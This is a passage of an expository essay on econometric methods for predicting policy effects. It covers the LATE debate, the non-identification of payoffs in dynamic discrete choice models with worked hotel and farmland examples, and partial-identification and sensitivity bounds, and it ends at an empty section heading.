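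Heckman makes a similar point about ordinary trials. People who dislike risk may refuse to take part, so the volunteers may not resemble the people a permanent programme would serve. Results from the programme LaLonde studied hint at how much this can matter. The experimental effect for men was $886, $1,794 or $306, depending on which trainees later researchers kept in the sample. Some of this variation is chance, because the samples are small, but there is no reason to expect the effect to be the same for everybody.

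The most important exchange of 2010 was about which people's responses a natural experiment measures. Suppose a city sends a half-price coupon for a bus pass to a random half of its commuters. Of those with a coupon, 30% buy a pass, compared with 20% of those without. The coupon group averages 3.0 bus trips a week and the others 2.6. If the coupon changes travel only by getting people to buy the pass, and puts nobody off buying one, the extra 0.4 trips must come from the 10% whom it persuaded. The pass therefore adds an average of 0.4/0.1 = 4 trips a week for these commuters. Guido Imbens and Angrist named this quantity the local average treatment effect in 1994.

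Now the city considers giving everyone a pass. This would mainly affect the 70% of commuters who turned it down even at half price. If they each made 4 extra trips, the plan would add 2.8 trips per commuter in the city; if they each made only one, it would add 0.7. However well the city ran the coupon experiment, it provides no evidence on these people. Heckman and Sergio Urzua argued that such an effect answers a policy question only if the policy moves the same people as the instrument, which here is the coupon. They also showed that with three or more options the estimate can blend different effects. For example, if a cheap train pass draws some people out of cars and others off buses, the city cannot tell from one number how much traffic fell. Angus Deaton complained that researchers let the choice of instrument determine what they study, then claim that this was what they had wanted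 to know.

Imbens replied in *Better LATE Than Nothing*, where LATE stands for local average treatment effect. He agreed that researchers would usually prefer to know the average effect for everyone, or for the people a new policy would reach, but said they report the local effect because the data can credibly establish it. Researchers who want to extend the estimate to other people can do so as a separate step, so that readers can see which part of the conclusion rests on extra assumptions. He thought a reliable estimate for a narrow group was still useful in a policy debate, but that a study reliable for no one contributed little.

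Imbens's position is persuasive for a city deciding whether to repeat the coupon scheme, but it doesn't cover the extra step of predicting the effect of free passes from the coupon results, which is the structural economist's job. Heckman and others have used the theory of choice to extend local effects to other groups, though only as far as the variation in the data or further assumptions allow.

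### What Rust concedes

John Rust, who helped found dynamic structural estimation, argued that everyone in the dispute relies on strong assumptions. In *Comments on "Structural vs. Atheoretic Approaches to Econometrics"* (Rust, 2010), an often polemical response to Keane, he called unconfoundedness more questionable than the assumption of normal distributions in Heckman's selection models, which at least allowed for unobserved differences. LaLonde's data support his doubts about unconfoundedness but provide little support for the selection models. Rust's broader claim is that simpler methods can rely on weaker theory only because they answer fewer questions. They typically cannot measure effects on people's welfare or predict how people will respond to a policy that has not yet happened.

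He also thought critics should ask whether a structural model fits the data and forecasts new data more accurately than its rivals, not whether it is misspecified, since every model is. This standard is reasonable but demanding, and it gives a policymaker little guidance until somebody has tested the forecasts.

Rust acknowledged that in a dynamic discrete choice model, the data do not pin down the utility function, the discount factor and the distribution of unseen factors, even under very strong general assumptions, such as that people's beliefs about the future match the true probabilities. The researcher also has to assume particular formulas. Heckman and Salvador Navarro had worried that results of this kind made estimating these models look arbitrary. Rust replied that a specific formula for utility need not be a stronger assumption than a general one about beliefs. That is true, but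 it gives no reason to think the formula is correct.

*The Limits of Inference with Theory* (Rust, 2014) is a review of Kenneth Wolpin's book *The Limits of Inference without Theory*. Rust agreed with Wolpin that economists learn more with theory than without it, but said that Wolpin had not been fair to the sceptics, and listed four limits. First, there may be no truly policy-invariant parameters. Second, economists cannot use data to choose between some theories without arbitrary extra assumptions. Third, the computations can become impossible. A model that describes each household by ten characteristics, each with ten possible values, has ten billion states to solve for. Fourth, many theories allow several outcomes. If a bus company runs frequent buses only when enough people ride, and people ride only when buses are frequent, full buses and empty buses are both consistent with the same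 preferences.

Rust also asked whether structural models had made policy forecasts much more reliable in the four decades since Lucas's paper. He thought the question was still open, because there were few clear cases in which such a model had measurably improved an actual policy.

### Demand models in the language of experiments

Part of the disagreement is about vocabulary. Experimenters use potential outcomes, which are the outcomes each person or city would have under each possible treatment. The researcher sees only one of them. Structural economists start from utilities and unobserved shocks. Edward Vytlacil showed in 2002 that the assumptions behind the local average treatment effect are equivalent to a selection model, in which people take the treatment when an index of its appeal passes a threshold. So in the coupon example, an experimenter who assumes that the coupon discourages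 nobody is using a simple model of choice.

Chen (2025), in *Reinterpreting demand estimation*, does the same for the standard models of market demand. Let Y(a) be the market shares that a city would have under a set a of prices and product characteristics. The models imply what Chen calls counterfactual homogeneity, that for any two sets a and a′,

Y(a′) = C(Y(a)),

where the function C is the same in every city. Two cities with the same shares under the same conditions must therefore have the same shares under all other conditions.

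To see how strong this assumption is, take two cities where the bus fare is $2 and 27% of commuters take the bus. Suppose that in a logit model a dollar is worth 0.5 units of utility in the first city and 1 unit in the second, where people have less money. Cutting the fare to $1 raises the share to 38% in the first city and 50% in the second. If the researcher cannot see which kind of city is which, past shares at $2 do not help, and even an experiment that set fares at random across many cities would reveal only averages. The standard models allow commuters within a city to differ in how they value money, but they do not allow the mix of commuters to differ between cities in ways the researcher cannot see.

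Chen proves that any model that determines the outcome for each particular market must make this assumption. Data on the choices of separate demographic groups do not remove the need for it, and the best-known result that uses such data assumes even more uniformity. But the assumption is probably false in many applications. In a classic model of car demand, a test rejects the related restriction that the spread of tastes for horsepower and mileage is the same across markets (p = 0.003).

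The experimenters can estimate an average effect without assuming that cities are alike, but they too need an assumption of that kind to apply the average to one city. Chen shows that, under some technical conditions, predicting with a structural model of this type is equivalent to extrapolating an average effect by a particular rule. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, Chen called the differences between the schools in demand estimation mainly cultural and notational. That goes a little too far, because the choice of rule can matter a great deal.

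Suppose a trial cuts the bus fare by a dollar in cities where 27% of commuters take the bus, and the share rises to 38%. A planner is considering the same cut in a city where only 5% take it. Adding the same 11 points predicts a share of 16%, and raising the share in the same proportion predicts 7%. The logit model, which assumes the cut adds the same amount to the utility of the bus everywhere, predicts 8%. All three predictions are consistent with the trial. Theory gives some reason to doubt the 16%, because a fare cut can win over only people who were already close to taking the bus, and a city with so few riders probably has fewer of them. An experimenter and a structural economist could agree on the trial's results and still disagree about this city, because the trial included no city like it.

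## Which predictions the data settle when preferences are not pinned down

In 1994, Rust himself had pointed out the gap he later conceded in dynamic discrete choice models, and Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar described it more fully in 2002. Forecasting can still work, because different utility functions that fit the same data can also give the same prediction about a new policy. For most policies they study, economists can now check whether the predictions agree.

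### Why many payoffs fit the same choices

Take a firm that decides each year whether to run a hotel in a small town. Its utility in a single year, usually called its payoff, is its profit. Now attach any amount h(x) you like to each state x, and change the payoff in every year by

h(x) − β × [expected h(x′)],

where x′ is next year's state. The firm gains h(x) this year whatever it does. It also loses the discounted expected value of h(x′), which can depend on its action, but it gets exactly that back next year. The change therefore makes no action more attractive than another, and the firm behaves as before. Liu and Lin (2026), in *What Variation Identifies Payoffs in a Dynamic Game?*, use this shift to explain why observed choices do not reveal profits. (Reward functions in machine learning have the same ambiguity.)

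Counting payoffs and choice frequencies gives the same answer. If the hotel was either open or closed last year, and demand is either good or bad, there are four states. With two actions, the researcher wants to estimate eight payoffs but observes only four independent choice frequencies, one for each state. In general, the number of payoffs exceeds the number of independent choice frequencies by the number of states.

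Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, put this into an equation that also shows what the missing numbers do to a forecast. Let π_a list the payoffs from action a in each state, and let F_a be the table of transition probabilities under that action. Assume that the researcher knows the discount factor β and the distribution of the unseen part of payoffs. In this notation the value of an action, earlier called Q, is

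v_a = π_a + βF_aV,

where V lists the value of being in each state before the firm learns this year's unseen influences. V is larger than v_a, because the firm is free to choose something other than a. Under the Gumbel assumption the gap is ψ_a = κ − ln p_a, where κ is a constant (about 0.58) and p_a is how often firms in each state choose a. So V = v_a + ψ_a, and putting the two equations together gives

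π_a = (I − βF_a)V − ψ_a,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix version of the number 1. The same equation holds for any action picked as a reference, called J. Solving it for V gives V = (I − βF_J)⁻¹(π_J + ψ_J), and substituting this into the equation for a gives

π_a = A_a π_J + b_a,

with A_a = (I − βF_a)(I − βF_J)⁻¹ and b_a = A_aψ_J − ψ_a.

The researcher can compute A_a and b_a from observed transitions and choice frequencies, but the data do not restrict π_J. For any values of π_J the researcher chooses, the equation gives payoffs for the other actions that reproduce the observed choices exactly.

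Researchers usually set the values that the data do not pin down to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013), in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit*, found that most studies of firms do this with the scrap value, which is what a firm gets for its assets when it closes. Others set fixed costs to zero. Economists often call this a normalization, but it is a stronger assumption than setting the bus's utility to zero in the commuting model.

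### When the free payoffs drop out

Let a tilde mark anything that belongs to the new policy. Choices under that policy satisfy the same kind of equation, π̃_a = Ã_aπ̃_J + b̃_a, and b̃_a determines the new choice frequencies. Suppose the policy adds known amounts g_a and g_J to the old payoffs. Replacing π_a with A_aπ_J + b_a and rearranging gives

b̃_a = b_a + g_a − Ã_a g_J + (A_a − Ã_a)π_J.

If the policy does not change the transition probabilities or the discount factor, Ã_a equals A_a and the last term vanishes. The remaining terms are known, so every choice of π_J gives the same prediction. If the transition probabilities change, the last term generally does not vanish, and the prediction depends on π_J, which the data cannot identify. Setting π_J to zero removes the term only by assumption.

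Aguirregabiria and Suzuki established both results for entry and exit, and Norets and Tang (2014) established them for two-action models generally in *Semiparametric Inference in Dynamic Binary Choice Models*. Peter Arcidiacono and Robert Miller extended the results to more than two actions and to environments that change over time. Kalouptsidi and her colleagues contributed a test that covers almost any change a researcher might simulate.

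Norets and Tang also describe what the data reveal as the difference between the total discounted payoff from taking one action for ever and the total from taking the other for ever. A known grant changes that difference by a known amount, but a change in the transition probabilities alters both totals, and the researcher needs the payoffs themselves to calculate by how much.

### A hotel with an unknown resale value

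Suppose that each year is good or bad for the hotel at random, with equal probability. After fixed costs, an open hotel makes $150,000 in a good year and loses $50,000 in a bad one. Opening after a year out of business costs another $300,000. A firm that closes can sell its building and equipment for $200,000 in a good year but gets nothing in a bad one. The discount factor is 0.9, and one unit of payoff is $100,000.

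The researcher knows none of these sums and sets the scrap value to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki worked out what the estimates then measure. The fitted entry cost is the true entry cost minus the scrap value, so opening appears to cost $100,000 in a good year and $300,000 in a bad one. The fitted profit is the true profit, minus the scrap value the firm gives up by staying open, plus the discounted scrap value it expects next year. That expected scrap value is $100,000, or $90,000 after discounting. In thousands of dollars, the fitted profit is therefore 150 − 200 + 90 = 40 in a good year and −50 − 0 + 90 = 40 in a bad one.

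This account of the business is badly wrong, but it fits the data perfectly. For example, for a hotel that is open at the start of a good year, the true values are $600,000 for staying open for ever and $200,000 for selling up for good. In the researcher's version they are $400,000 and zero. The difference is $400,000 in both cases, as Norets and Tang's result requires.

The table shows how the firm behaves now, how it would respond to a $50,000 grant for opening, and what would happen if a new motorway made four out of five years good.

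| | Now | With the grant, both versions | With the motorway, true payoffs | With the motorway, scrap value set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening in a good year | 59% | 64% | 69% | 52% |
| Chance of opening in a bad year | 16% | 19% | 23% | 13% |
| Chance that an open hotel stays open | 79% | 75% | 86% | 75% |

The two versions predict the same effects for the grant, including the slightly surprising result that open hotels close more often because reopening has become cheaper. For the motorway, they predict effects in opposite directions. Hotels actually become more likely to open and to stay open, but the researcher predicts that they become less likely to do either.

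The researcher's profit figure still treats next year's expected sale price as worth $90,000 today. With more good years, that price rises to $160,000, which is worth $144,000 today. The $54,000 difference is the term (A_a − Ã_a)π_J, which the researcher's figure omits. In the researcher's version, good years only make entry cheap and bring an open hotel no extra profit. When good years are more frequent, a firm therefore loses little by closing and waiting for the next one.

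If the assets always fetched $100,000, their expected sale price would be the same with or without the motorway. The missing term would be 0.9 × (100,000 − 100,000) = 0, so setting the scrap value to zero would not distort the prediction, even though the true value is not zero.

Published simulations follow the same pattern. In one by Kalouptsidi and colleagues, the scrap value is constant and the demand process changes. The true model predicts that the chance of entry when demand is weakest will rise from 73% to 87%, and so do a version with the scrap value set to zero and a version with fixed costs set to zero. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki let the scrap value rise with the price of land, then lowered the average land price by 10%. At any given land price, firms should have become less likely to enter or to stay, because they expected land to be cheaper later, but the model with a zero scrap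 value predicted that they would become more likely to do both.

Simulations of this kind are common in applied work. Allan Collard-Wexler set scrap values to zero in a study of how swings in demand affect concrete plants. Aguirregabiria and Suzuki note that this is harmless if demand doesn't affect the price a plant would fetch. Researchers can investigate this condition by studying resale markets, and it will not always hold. In shipping, Myrto Kalouptsidi found that the prices of ships sold for demolition vary greatly with market conditions.

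### Percentages, menus and welfare

The effect of a subsidy is riskier to predict when the subsidy is written as a percentage than when it is written in dollars. Suppose the hotel grant covers a sixth of the entry cost. The true cost is $300,000, so the grant is worth $50,000, but a researcher who believes that entry costs $100,000 in good years will simulate a grant of about $17,000 in those years.

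Kalouptsidi and colleagues show how much the predicted effect of a subsidy can depend on which value the researcher sets to zero. In their model, the true entry cost is 9. With the scrap value set to zero, the fitted entry cost is −0.5, so a 10% subsidy acts as a small tax. With fixed costs set to zero instead, the fitted entry cost is 113.5, so the subsidy is worth 11.35. In the true model, the subsidy raises the chance of entry from 73% to 80% when demand is weakest. The first version predicts a slight fall, and the second predicts a rise to 99.8%. If the researcher specifies the same subsidy as a cut of 0.9 in the entry cost, all versions predict 80%.

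The same problem affects Rust's own 1987 study of when a bus company replaced its engines. He varied the cost of replacement to trace out demand for new engines. If the variation represents a percentage rise in that cost, for example from higher mechanics' wages, the prediction depends on his assumptions that replacement costs the same at every mileage and that a bus with a new engine costs nothing to run.

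If a policy changes only payoffs, and does so linearly, the data settle its effects on behaviour for every set of transition probabilities in very few cases. The policy can add known amounts to payoffs, multiply all payoffs by one number, or add the same amount to all of them (which does not affect behaviour). If the known amounts are in money, the researcher must also know how much a dollar is worth in units of payoff, which data on prices and profits can often show.

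If a policy removes an option, the data still settle the prediction if the transition probabilities for the remaining options stay the same, because the payoff equation still links those options. Economists have simulated the removal of a welfare programme in this way. If a policy adds an option, the data settle the prediction only if the new option's payoffs are a weighted combination of the existing options' payoffs, with weights that sum to one, and its transition probabilities match. The forecast for the unbuilt train relied on a similar idea.

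Researchers also give one group the costs or tastes of another, for example to predict how many dentists would open practices in a poorly served area if entry cost what it does elsewhere. The data can settle the answer only if the swap covers all of the actions and the two groups have suitably similar transition probabilities.

Predicting people's welfare requires more than predicting their behaviour. When a policy is a known transfer, the data settle both. In the hotel example, the grant is worth a little over $90,000 on average to a closed firm in both versions, counting all the future years in which the firm might claim it. If a policy instead doubles every payoff, the data settle how choices change but not how much better off the firm is, because that depends on how large the payoffs were to begin with.

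### Farmland in the United States

Kalouptsidi and colleagues tested how much this matters in practice using Paul Scott's model of American farmland. In the model, the owner of a field decides each year whether to plant crops. The payoff depends on crop returns, which researchers can measure, and on the cost of switching between uses, which they cannot. Scott had assumed that leaving a field out of crops involves no such cost.

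The authors estimated the model with that assumption and then without it, using the sale prices of fields to measure what land was worth to its owners. Their data covered 515 counties from 2010 to 2013, and 132 of them from 2008. A statistical test rejected the zero values that Scott had assumed.

They then made two predictions with each version. The first was the effect of a lasting 10% rise in crop returns, which matters for policies such as biofuel mandates. Both versions gave an elasticity of 0.57, so cropland would grow by about 5.7%. The two results had to match because the change affects only the part of the payoff that the data identify.

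The second prediction was for a policy similar to a fertilizer tax. Resting a field for a year lets the soil recover, which saves fertilizer later, so the policy raised the cost of replanting a field that had just grown crops by 10% of the benefit of resting it. With Scott's zeros, planting cost $722 an acre after a year of crops and $2,584 after a year without them. Resting a field therefore appeared to be harmful, the "tax" became a subsidy, and predicted cropland grew by 32%. With land prices in the model, the two costs were $1,229 and $1,119, so resting had a benefit and predicted cropland shrank by 16%.

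The second version is more believable, but the size of the effect remains uncertain, because the 95% confidence interval for the $1,119 estimate runs from $284 to $4,020. Using land prices also requires assuming that a field sells for exactly what it is worth to a typical owner. The agreement on crop returns is the firmer finding, because it doesn't depend on whether the zeros or the land prices are right, though it still depends on the rest of the model.

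### Narrowing the range of payoffs

When a prediction does depend on π_J, the researcher can look for more data or accept a range of predictions. Useful data include land prices and, as Aguirregabiria and Suzuki suggest, the prices at which whole firms are sold. Norets and Tang show that payoffs can be identified if groups with the same payoffs face different transition probabilities. For example, two groups of workers might feel the same about retirement but have different earnings prospects. It is hard to check, however, that the groups really have the same tastes. *Dynamic Discrete-Continuous Choice Models* (2025) uses a second decision, such as how much a person consumes as well as whether they work. The amount consumed reveals information about the value of an extra dollar that a yes-or-no choice does not.

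The discussion so far has assumed that the discount factor is known. According to *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu, 2026), most studies fix it between 0.9 and 0.99 because it cannot be inferred from choice frequencies alone. One remedy is an exclusion restriction, such as the assumption that an event affects future payoffs but not this year's. If news of a factory that will open next year persuades a firm to open its hotel now, the firm must put some weight on next year's payoff. *Identifying Present-Biased Discount Functions in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) applies exclusion restrictions to people who also put extra weight on the present.

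Hao and colleagues rely instead on restrictions from economic theory, for example that the payoff from planting corn rises with its profitability. These can identify the discount factor, and sometimes the payoffs, without fixing the payoff of any action in advance. They applied the method to fields in Story County, Iowa, from 2012 to 2023. For farmers who planted corn after corn about 40% of the time, the discount factor lay between 0.681 and 0.848. If that is right, these farmers care much less about the future than most modellers assume, and a model with the usual discount factor would mispredict how they respond to a lasting policy.

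Identification also doesn't establish how much data a researcher needs. Liu and Lin studied games in which each firm's profit depends on what its rivals do. A researcher can learn how much a rival matters only if the rival behaves differently in different markets. Tiny differences are enough in principle, but the estimates become very imprecise as the differences shrink. In their data on 241 American air routes, Southwest was active 95.4% of the time, so its behaviour varied little. Even the best-measured effect of its presence on American Airlines' payoffs had a confidence interval about six times as wide as the whole range of behaviour in the data. Narrowing the interval to that range would take roughly 35 times as much information.

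## How far a prediction depends on its assumptions

When the data don't determine a prediction, a researcher can always add an assumption that does. A more cautious researcher can report every prediction that the data and some weaker assumptions allow, or gradually loosen an assumption and measure how much the prediction changes. Leamer similarly asked researchers in 1983 to publish their highest and lowest estimates, but these newer methods don't require fitting a long list of models one at a time.

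### Choices from a new menu

A quantity is partially identified when data and assumptions narrow it to a set of values but not to a single value. Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, traces the idea to early work by Frisch and others, who put bounds on regression coefficients when the data contained measurement errors. She credits Charles Manski with turning it into a systematic research programme from 1989. Manski (2007), in *Partial Identification of Counterfactual Choice Probabilities*, applied it to choices from menus that nobody has yet faced.

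Suppose that 73% of commuters in one city drive and the rest take the bus. In a second city, where people have the same mix of tastes, the choice is between the car and a train, and 62% drive. The first city plans to open the same train. Manski's approach assumes each commuter ranks the three options and uses the observed shares to learn how common the rankings are. After the train opens, only people who prefer the car to both alternatives will drive. Their share is at most 62%, because 38% prefer the train to the car. It is at least 35%, the share left if the 38% who prefer the train to the car and the 27% who prefer the bus are entirely different people.

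The range of 35% to 62% for the share of drivers requires only that people have strict preferences and that the two cities are alike. It does not require a formula for utility or a distribution of unseen tastes. The logit formula's prediction of 51% lies well inside this range. Without data from the second city, the share could be anything from 0% to 73%.

Manski's second application adds the assumption that each person's utility is a weighted sum of an option's attributes, with weights that can vary across people in any way. This can narrow the range of predictions a great deal, sometimes to a very precise prediction that few planners would believe. If the train is exactly halfway between the car and the bus in both time and cost, and nothing else matters, its utility for every commuter is the average of the other two. That average can never be higher than both, so the model predicts that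 no one will take the train.

Kitamura and Stoye (2019), in *Nonparametric Counterfactuals in Random Utility Models*, derived the tightest possible bounds of this kind for consumer demand. Their bounds apply when the researcher sees different people at different times and puts no limit on how their tastes vary.

### Bounds for firms that plan ahead

In dynamic models the payoffs are uncertain, because many sets of payoffs fit the same choices. For the hotel in a town that is getting a motorway, the chance of opening in a good year was 59% before the motorway. The predicted chance with the motorway was 69% using the true scrap values and 52% using scrap values of zero. The true scrap value was $200,000 higher in good years than in bad ones. A researcher who knows only that this gap is between zero and $200,000 should therefore report a range of 52% to 69%, and say that the motorway might either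 encourage or discourage new hotels.

Kalouptsidi, Kitamura and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Analysis for Structural Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, provide a general way to compute such ranges. The researcher supplies the observed choice frequencies and transition probabilities, any restrictions on payoffs that seem safe, the policy, and the outcome of interest, such as the share of firms that stay open. A computer then searches over payoffs π and new choice frequencies p̃ for the largest value of the outcome, subject to three conditions:

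- The payoffs reproduce the observed choices, so π_a = A_aπ_J + b_a for every action a.
- The payoffs satisfy the restrictions.
- The new choice frequencies are the best responses to the policy, so π̃_a = Ã_aπ̃_J + b̃_a, where b̃_a depends on p̃.

A second search finds the smallest value. Under mild conditions, every value between the smallest and the largest is also possible, so these two endpoints describe the whole range. The basic method still takes the discount factor and the distribution of the unobserved part of payoffs as known.

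The authors first tested this on an invented firm, for which they knew the right answer. A subsidy covering 20% of the entry cost reduces the firm's long-run chance of being in the market by 6.4 percentage points, because a firm that can return cheaply is quicker to leave. They began with restrictions that few people would dispute: fixed and entry costs are not negative, a firm outside the market earns nothing, and the researcher can measure profits before fixed costs. Under these restrictions, the effect could be anywhere from a fall of about 12 percentage points to no change.

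They then assumed that profits are higher when demand is higher, and that entering costs more than one period's profit but less than the firm could expect to earn by staying for ever. These restrictions raised the smallest possible fall to 3.4 points, so the direction of the effect was no longer in doubt. They also ruled out the usual assumption that the scrap value is zero. Finally, they assumed that the scrap value does not vary with demand. This removed one of the two remaining free payoffs but raised the smallest possible fall only to 4.2 points, which shows that a restriction can narrow the possible payoffs a lot while narrowing the predicted effect of a policy only a little.

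### Which export subsidy works best?

Sanghamitra Das, Mark Roberts and James Tybout used a dynamic model in 2007 to compare ways of subsidizing exports from Colombia. A government could add 2% to firms' export revenue, pay 28% of the yearly fixed cost of exporting, or pay 25% of the cost of starting to export. They assumed that firms recover nothing when they stop exporting (a scrap value of zero) and that fixed and entry costs never change. Under these assumptions, revenue subsidies produced the most extra export revenue per peso spent, followed by fixed-cost subsidies and then entry subsidies.

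Kalouptsidi and colleagues then applied the same three sets of restrictions they had used for the invented firm to the data on 64 knitting mills from 1981 to 1991. The table shows the extra export revenue for each peso of subsidy.

| Subsidy | Basic restrictions | Adding limits on profits and entry costs | Adding a constant scrap value | 90% confidence interval with all restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
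| Export revenue | 15.1 | 15.1 | 15.1 | 13.5 to 18.0 |
| Fixed cost | 11.6 to 17.1 | 11.7 to 13.3 | 11.9 to 12.6 | 11.0 to 13.7 |
| Entry cost | 6.1 to 13.2 | 7.9 to 12.9 | 8.9 to 9.4 | 5.0 to 13.6 |

The revenue subsidy has a single value under every set of assumptions because the researcher can calculate from export revenue how much it changes payoffs. Under the basic restrictions, the fixed-cost subsidy might be better or worse than the revenue subsidy. Under the limits on profits and entry costs, the revenue subsidy ranks first, but the ranges for the other two subsidies still overlap. Only assuming a constant scrap value produces the full ranking from 2007.

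The scrap value affects which firms leave. If firms with low export revenue gain the most from leaving, an entry subsidy encourages them to move in and out of exporting while the stronger exporters stay, and the subsidy does fairly well per peso. A constant scrap value rules out this pattern. The choice data cannot show whether the pattern is realistic for knitting mills, so judging that requires evidence about the industry.

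The ranking is less certain than the fourth column suggests, because the confidence intervals, which allow for the small sample, overlap even when all the restrictions hold. But the overlap doesn't prove that the order could be reversed, since the payoffs that make one subsidy look good might do the same for the other. A range for the difference between two subsidies would compare them more directly.

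### Health insurance in California

In *Nonparametric Estimates of Demand in the California Health Insurance Exchange*, Tebaldi, Torgovitsky and Yang (2023) computed bounds on the effect of cutting government subsidies for insurance premiums, without assuming a shape for the distribution of unseen tastes. They found that a $10 cut in monthly subsidies would reduce the proportion of subsidized adults with coverage by between 1.8% and 6.7%.

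Comparable mixed logit models, which do assume a shape, tended to put price sensitivity near the lower end of the bounds. The logit figures could be right, but a government that relied on them would overlook larger losses of coverage that are also consistent with the data. The loss could be almost four times the smallest possible loss.

For a second policy, removing the heavily subsidized "Silver" plans, Tebaldi and colleagues found that the data were consistent with a wide range of effects on consumer surplus, the value that buyers get from their plans beyond what they pay. The mixed logit estimates fell above or below that range, depending on which tastes the model allowed to vary. Sampling error aside, any model that met the weaker assumptions behind the range and fitted the same choices perfectly would give an answer inside it, so the logit models either fitted the choices imperfectly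 or relied on further assumptions.

The bounds for the Silver plans are too wide to guide a decision by themselves. A logit model gives a more precise estimate, but only by making an assumption about unobserved tastes that the data don't support. An official who has to decide anyway must choose how much weight to give each end of the range. A similar choice arises when a machine infers rewards from behaviour and several rewards fit what it has observed.

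### Loosening the distribution of unseen tastes

Most structural models assume a particular distribution for the unobserved part of utility, usually the Gumbel, because it makes the computation easy. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, Christensen and Connault (2023) developed a way to measure how much this choice affects predictions. They find the smallest and largest predictions possible when the true distribution F is within a distance δ of the assumed one, F*. Each candidate distribution must still fit the observed choices, but the preference parameters can change to make it fit. At δ = 0, the range contains only the usual prediction. As δ grows, the range approaches what the data allow with no assumption about the distribution's shape.

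One common measure of distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, under F, of log(f/f*), where f and f* are the two densities. Searching over every distribution within that distance sounds hopeless, since a distribution can vary in infinitely many ways. But at given preference parameters, the distribution that produces the largest prediction has a simple form. It multiplies the assumed density at each value u of the unseen tastes by a factor proportional to

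exp([k(u) − λ′g(u)]/η).

Here k(u) is what people with tastes u contribute to the prediction, and g(u) is what they contribute to the choice shares and other quantities that the model must match. The formula gives more weight to tastes that raise the prediction. The numbers in λ keep the model consistent with the data, and η keeps F within the permitted distance. The computer therefore has to find only η and one number in λ for each quantity, then repeat the search for different values of the preference parameters.

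In the 2021 version of the paper, Christensen and Connault applied the method, with a closely related distance, to Rust's model of when a bus company replaces engines. They asked how much the company would gain if maintenance cost 10% less. With Gumbel tastes, the gain is about 73 units of utility. It can range from 44.6 to 105.4 at δ = 0.01, and from nearly zero to 160.5 at δ = 1.

A distance of 0.01 is tiny, about that between a Gumbel distribution and the same distribution shifted by 0.14 units of utility, which is worth less than three minutes of travel time in the commuting example. On a graph, the distributions that produce 44.6 and 105.4 look almost the same as the one Rust assumed.

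The fitted costs explain why the gain varies so much. Rust's maintenance-cost parameter is 2.29 with Gumbel tastes, 1.40 at the low end of the δ = 0.01 range and 3.31 at the high end. The replacement cost moves with it, from 10.2 to 7.3 at the low end and 13.4 at the high end, so that the model still predicts the same replacements. A 10% cut is worth more when the cost is larger, and the gain is almost exactly proportional to the maintenance cost. The percentage subsidy for hotels was hard to predict for a similar reason.

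Christensen and Connault's other application re-examined a finding by Pierre-André Chiappori, Bernard Salanié and Yoram Weiss about what American women gain in the marriage market from finishing college. For white women born between 1941 and 1968, the estimated gain had risen from clearly negative to clearly positive. At δ = 0.01, the range included both negative and positive gains for every birth year. Most of the uncertainty came from estimating preferences. When Christensen and Connault held the preference parameters at their original values and varied only the distribution, the range was narrow. They recovered the upward trend at δ = 0.01 by requiring some symmetry in women's unseen tastes for different types of husband, but larger values of δ still gave very wide ranges.

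A wide range of predictions can still be useful. The 2019 draft included an invented market in which two firms decide whether to enter and the government introduces a tax. If profit shocks are normally distributed, the tax lowers the chance that exactly one firm enters from 75% to 14%. Without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, the chance after the tax could be anywhere between 0% and 38%. The 14% figure is therefore not reliable, but if the rest of the model is right, the tax still cuts the chance of a monopoly by roughly half or more.

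That condition applies to all these ranges. Christensen and Connault kept Rust's assumption that maintenance costs rise in a straight line with mileage, and Kalouptsidi and colleagues kept the assumption that the distribution of unseen payoffs is known. A narrow range means that the prediction does not depend much on the assumption the researcher loosened, but the prediction could still be wrong if an assumption the researcher kept is false.

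### Which data move the estimate?

In 2017 Isaiah Andrews, Matthew Gentzkow and Jesse Shapiro proposed that researchers publish a matrix showing how much each feature of the data affects their estimates:

Λ = −(G′WG)⁻¹G′W.

It applies to estimators that choose parameters to make a model match certain features of the data, called moments. The list g holds the gaps between the observed moments and the model's predictions. G shows how much each gap changes when each parameter changes, and W holds the researcher's weights on the gaps. Each entry of Λ is the change in one parameter estimate per unit of a small shift in one gap. A reader who suspects that the model leaves something out, and can say how much this shifts the moments, can multiply the shift by Λ to get the approximate error in the estimates.

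For a small case, suppose that only travel time matters to commuters and that a minute is worth b units of utility. The car is 10 minutes faster than the bus for one group and 20 minutes faster for another. In a logit model, the logarithm of the ratio of drivers to bus riders should be 10b in the first group and 20b in the second. The gaps are the observed logarithms minus these predictions, so G is a column containing −10 and −20. With equal weights, G′WG = 100 + 400 = 500, and

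Λ = (10/500, 20/500) = (0.02, 0.04).

The estimate of b is twice as sensitive to the second group as to the first. Suppose b is really 0.05, but many people in the second group have free parking at work, which the model ignores and which raises the group's logarithm by 0.25. The error in b is 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, so the researcher estimates b as 0.06. For commuters whose car is 20 minutes faster than the bus and 10 minutes faster than the new train, this error raises the predicted share who keep driving from 51% to 54%. Doubling the weight on the first group would change Λ to about (0.033, 0.033) and reduce the error in b to 0.008.

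The matrix is easy to compute because the researcher usually needs G and W anyway to calculate margins of error. But as Christensen and Connault point out, it takes the model as given and covers only errors in the moments. It does not show what would happen if unseen tastes for the bus and the train were correlated.

It is also a local measure, meaning that it relies on slopes at the estimated values. The slopes are constant in the parking example, so the answer is exact, but most structural models are not so simple, and a local measure can then be badly wrong. Christensen and Connault's 2019 draft builds one for the distribution of unseen payoffs and applies it to a hypothetical monopolist who gets a subsidy worth 10% of the entry cost. When demand is high, the subsidy raises the predicted chance of entry from 93.6% to 95.0%. The local measure s is 0.020, and the range is the prediction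 plus or minus √(sδ), which is 89.5% to 100.4% at δ = 0.15. The upper figure is impossible, and the lower one implies that a subsidy could discourage entry. The full calculation gives 93.6% to 100%. The local range is accurate only when δ is very small, so it is least helpful to a reader who suspects that the model is seriously wrong.

### Transparency and its limits

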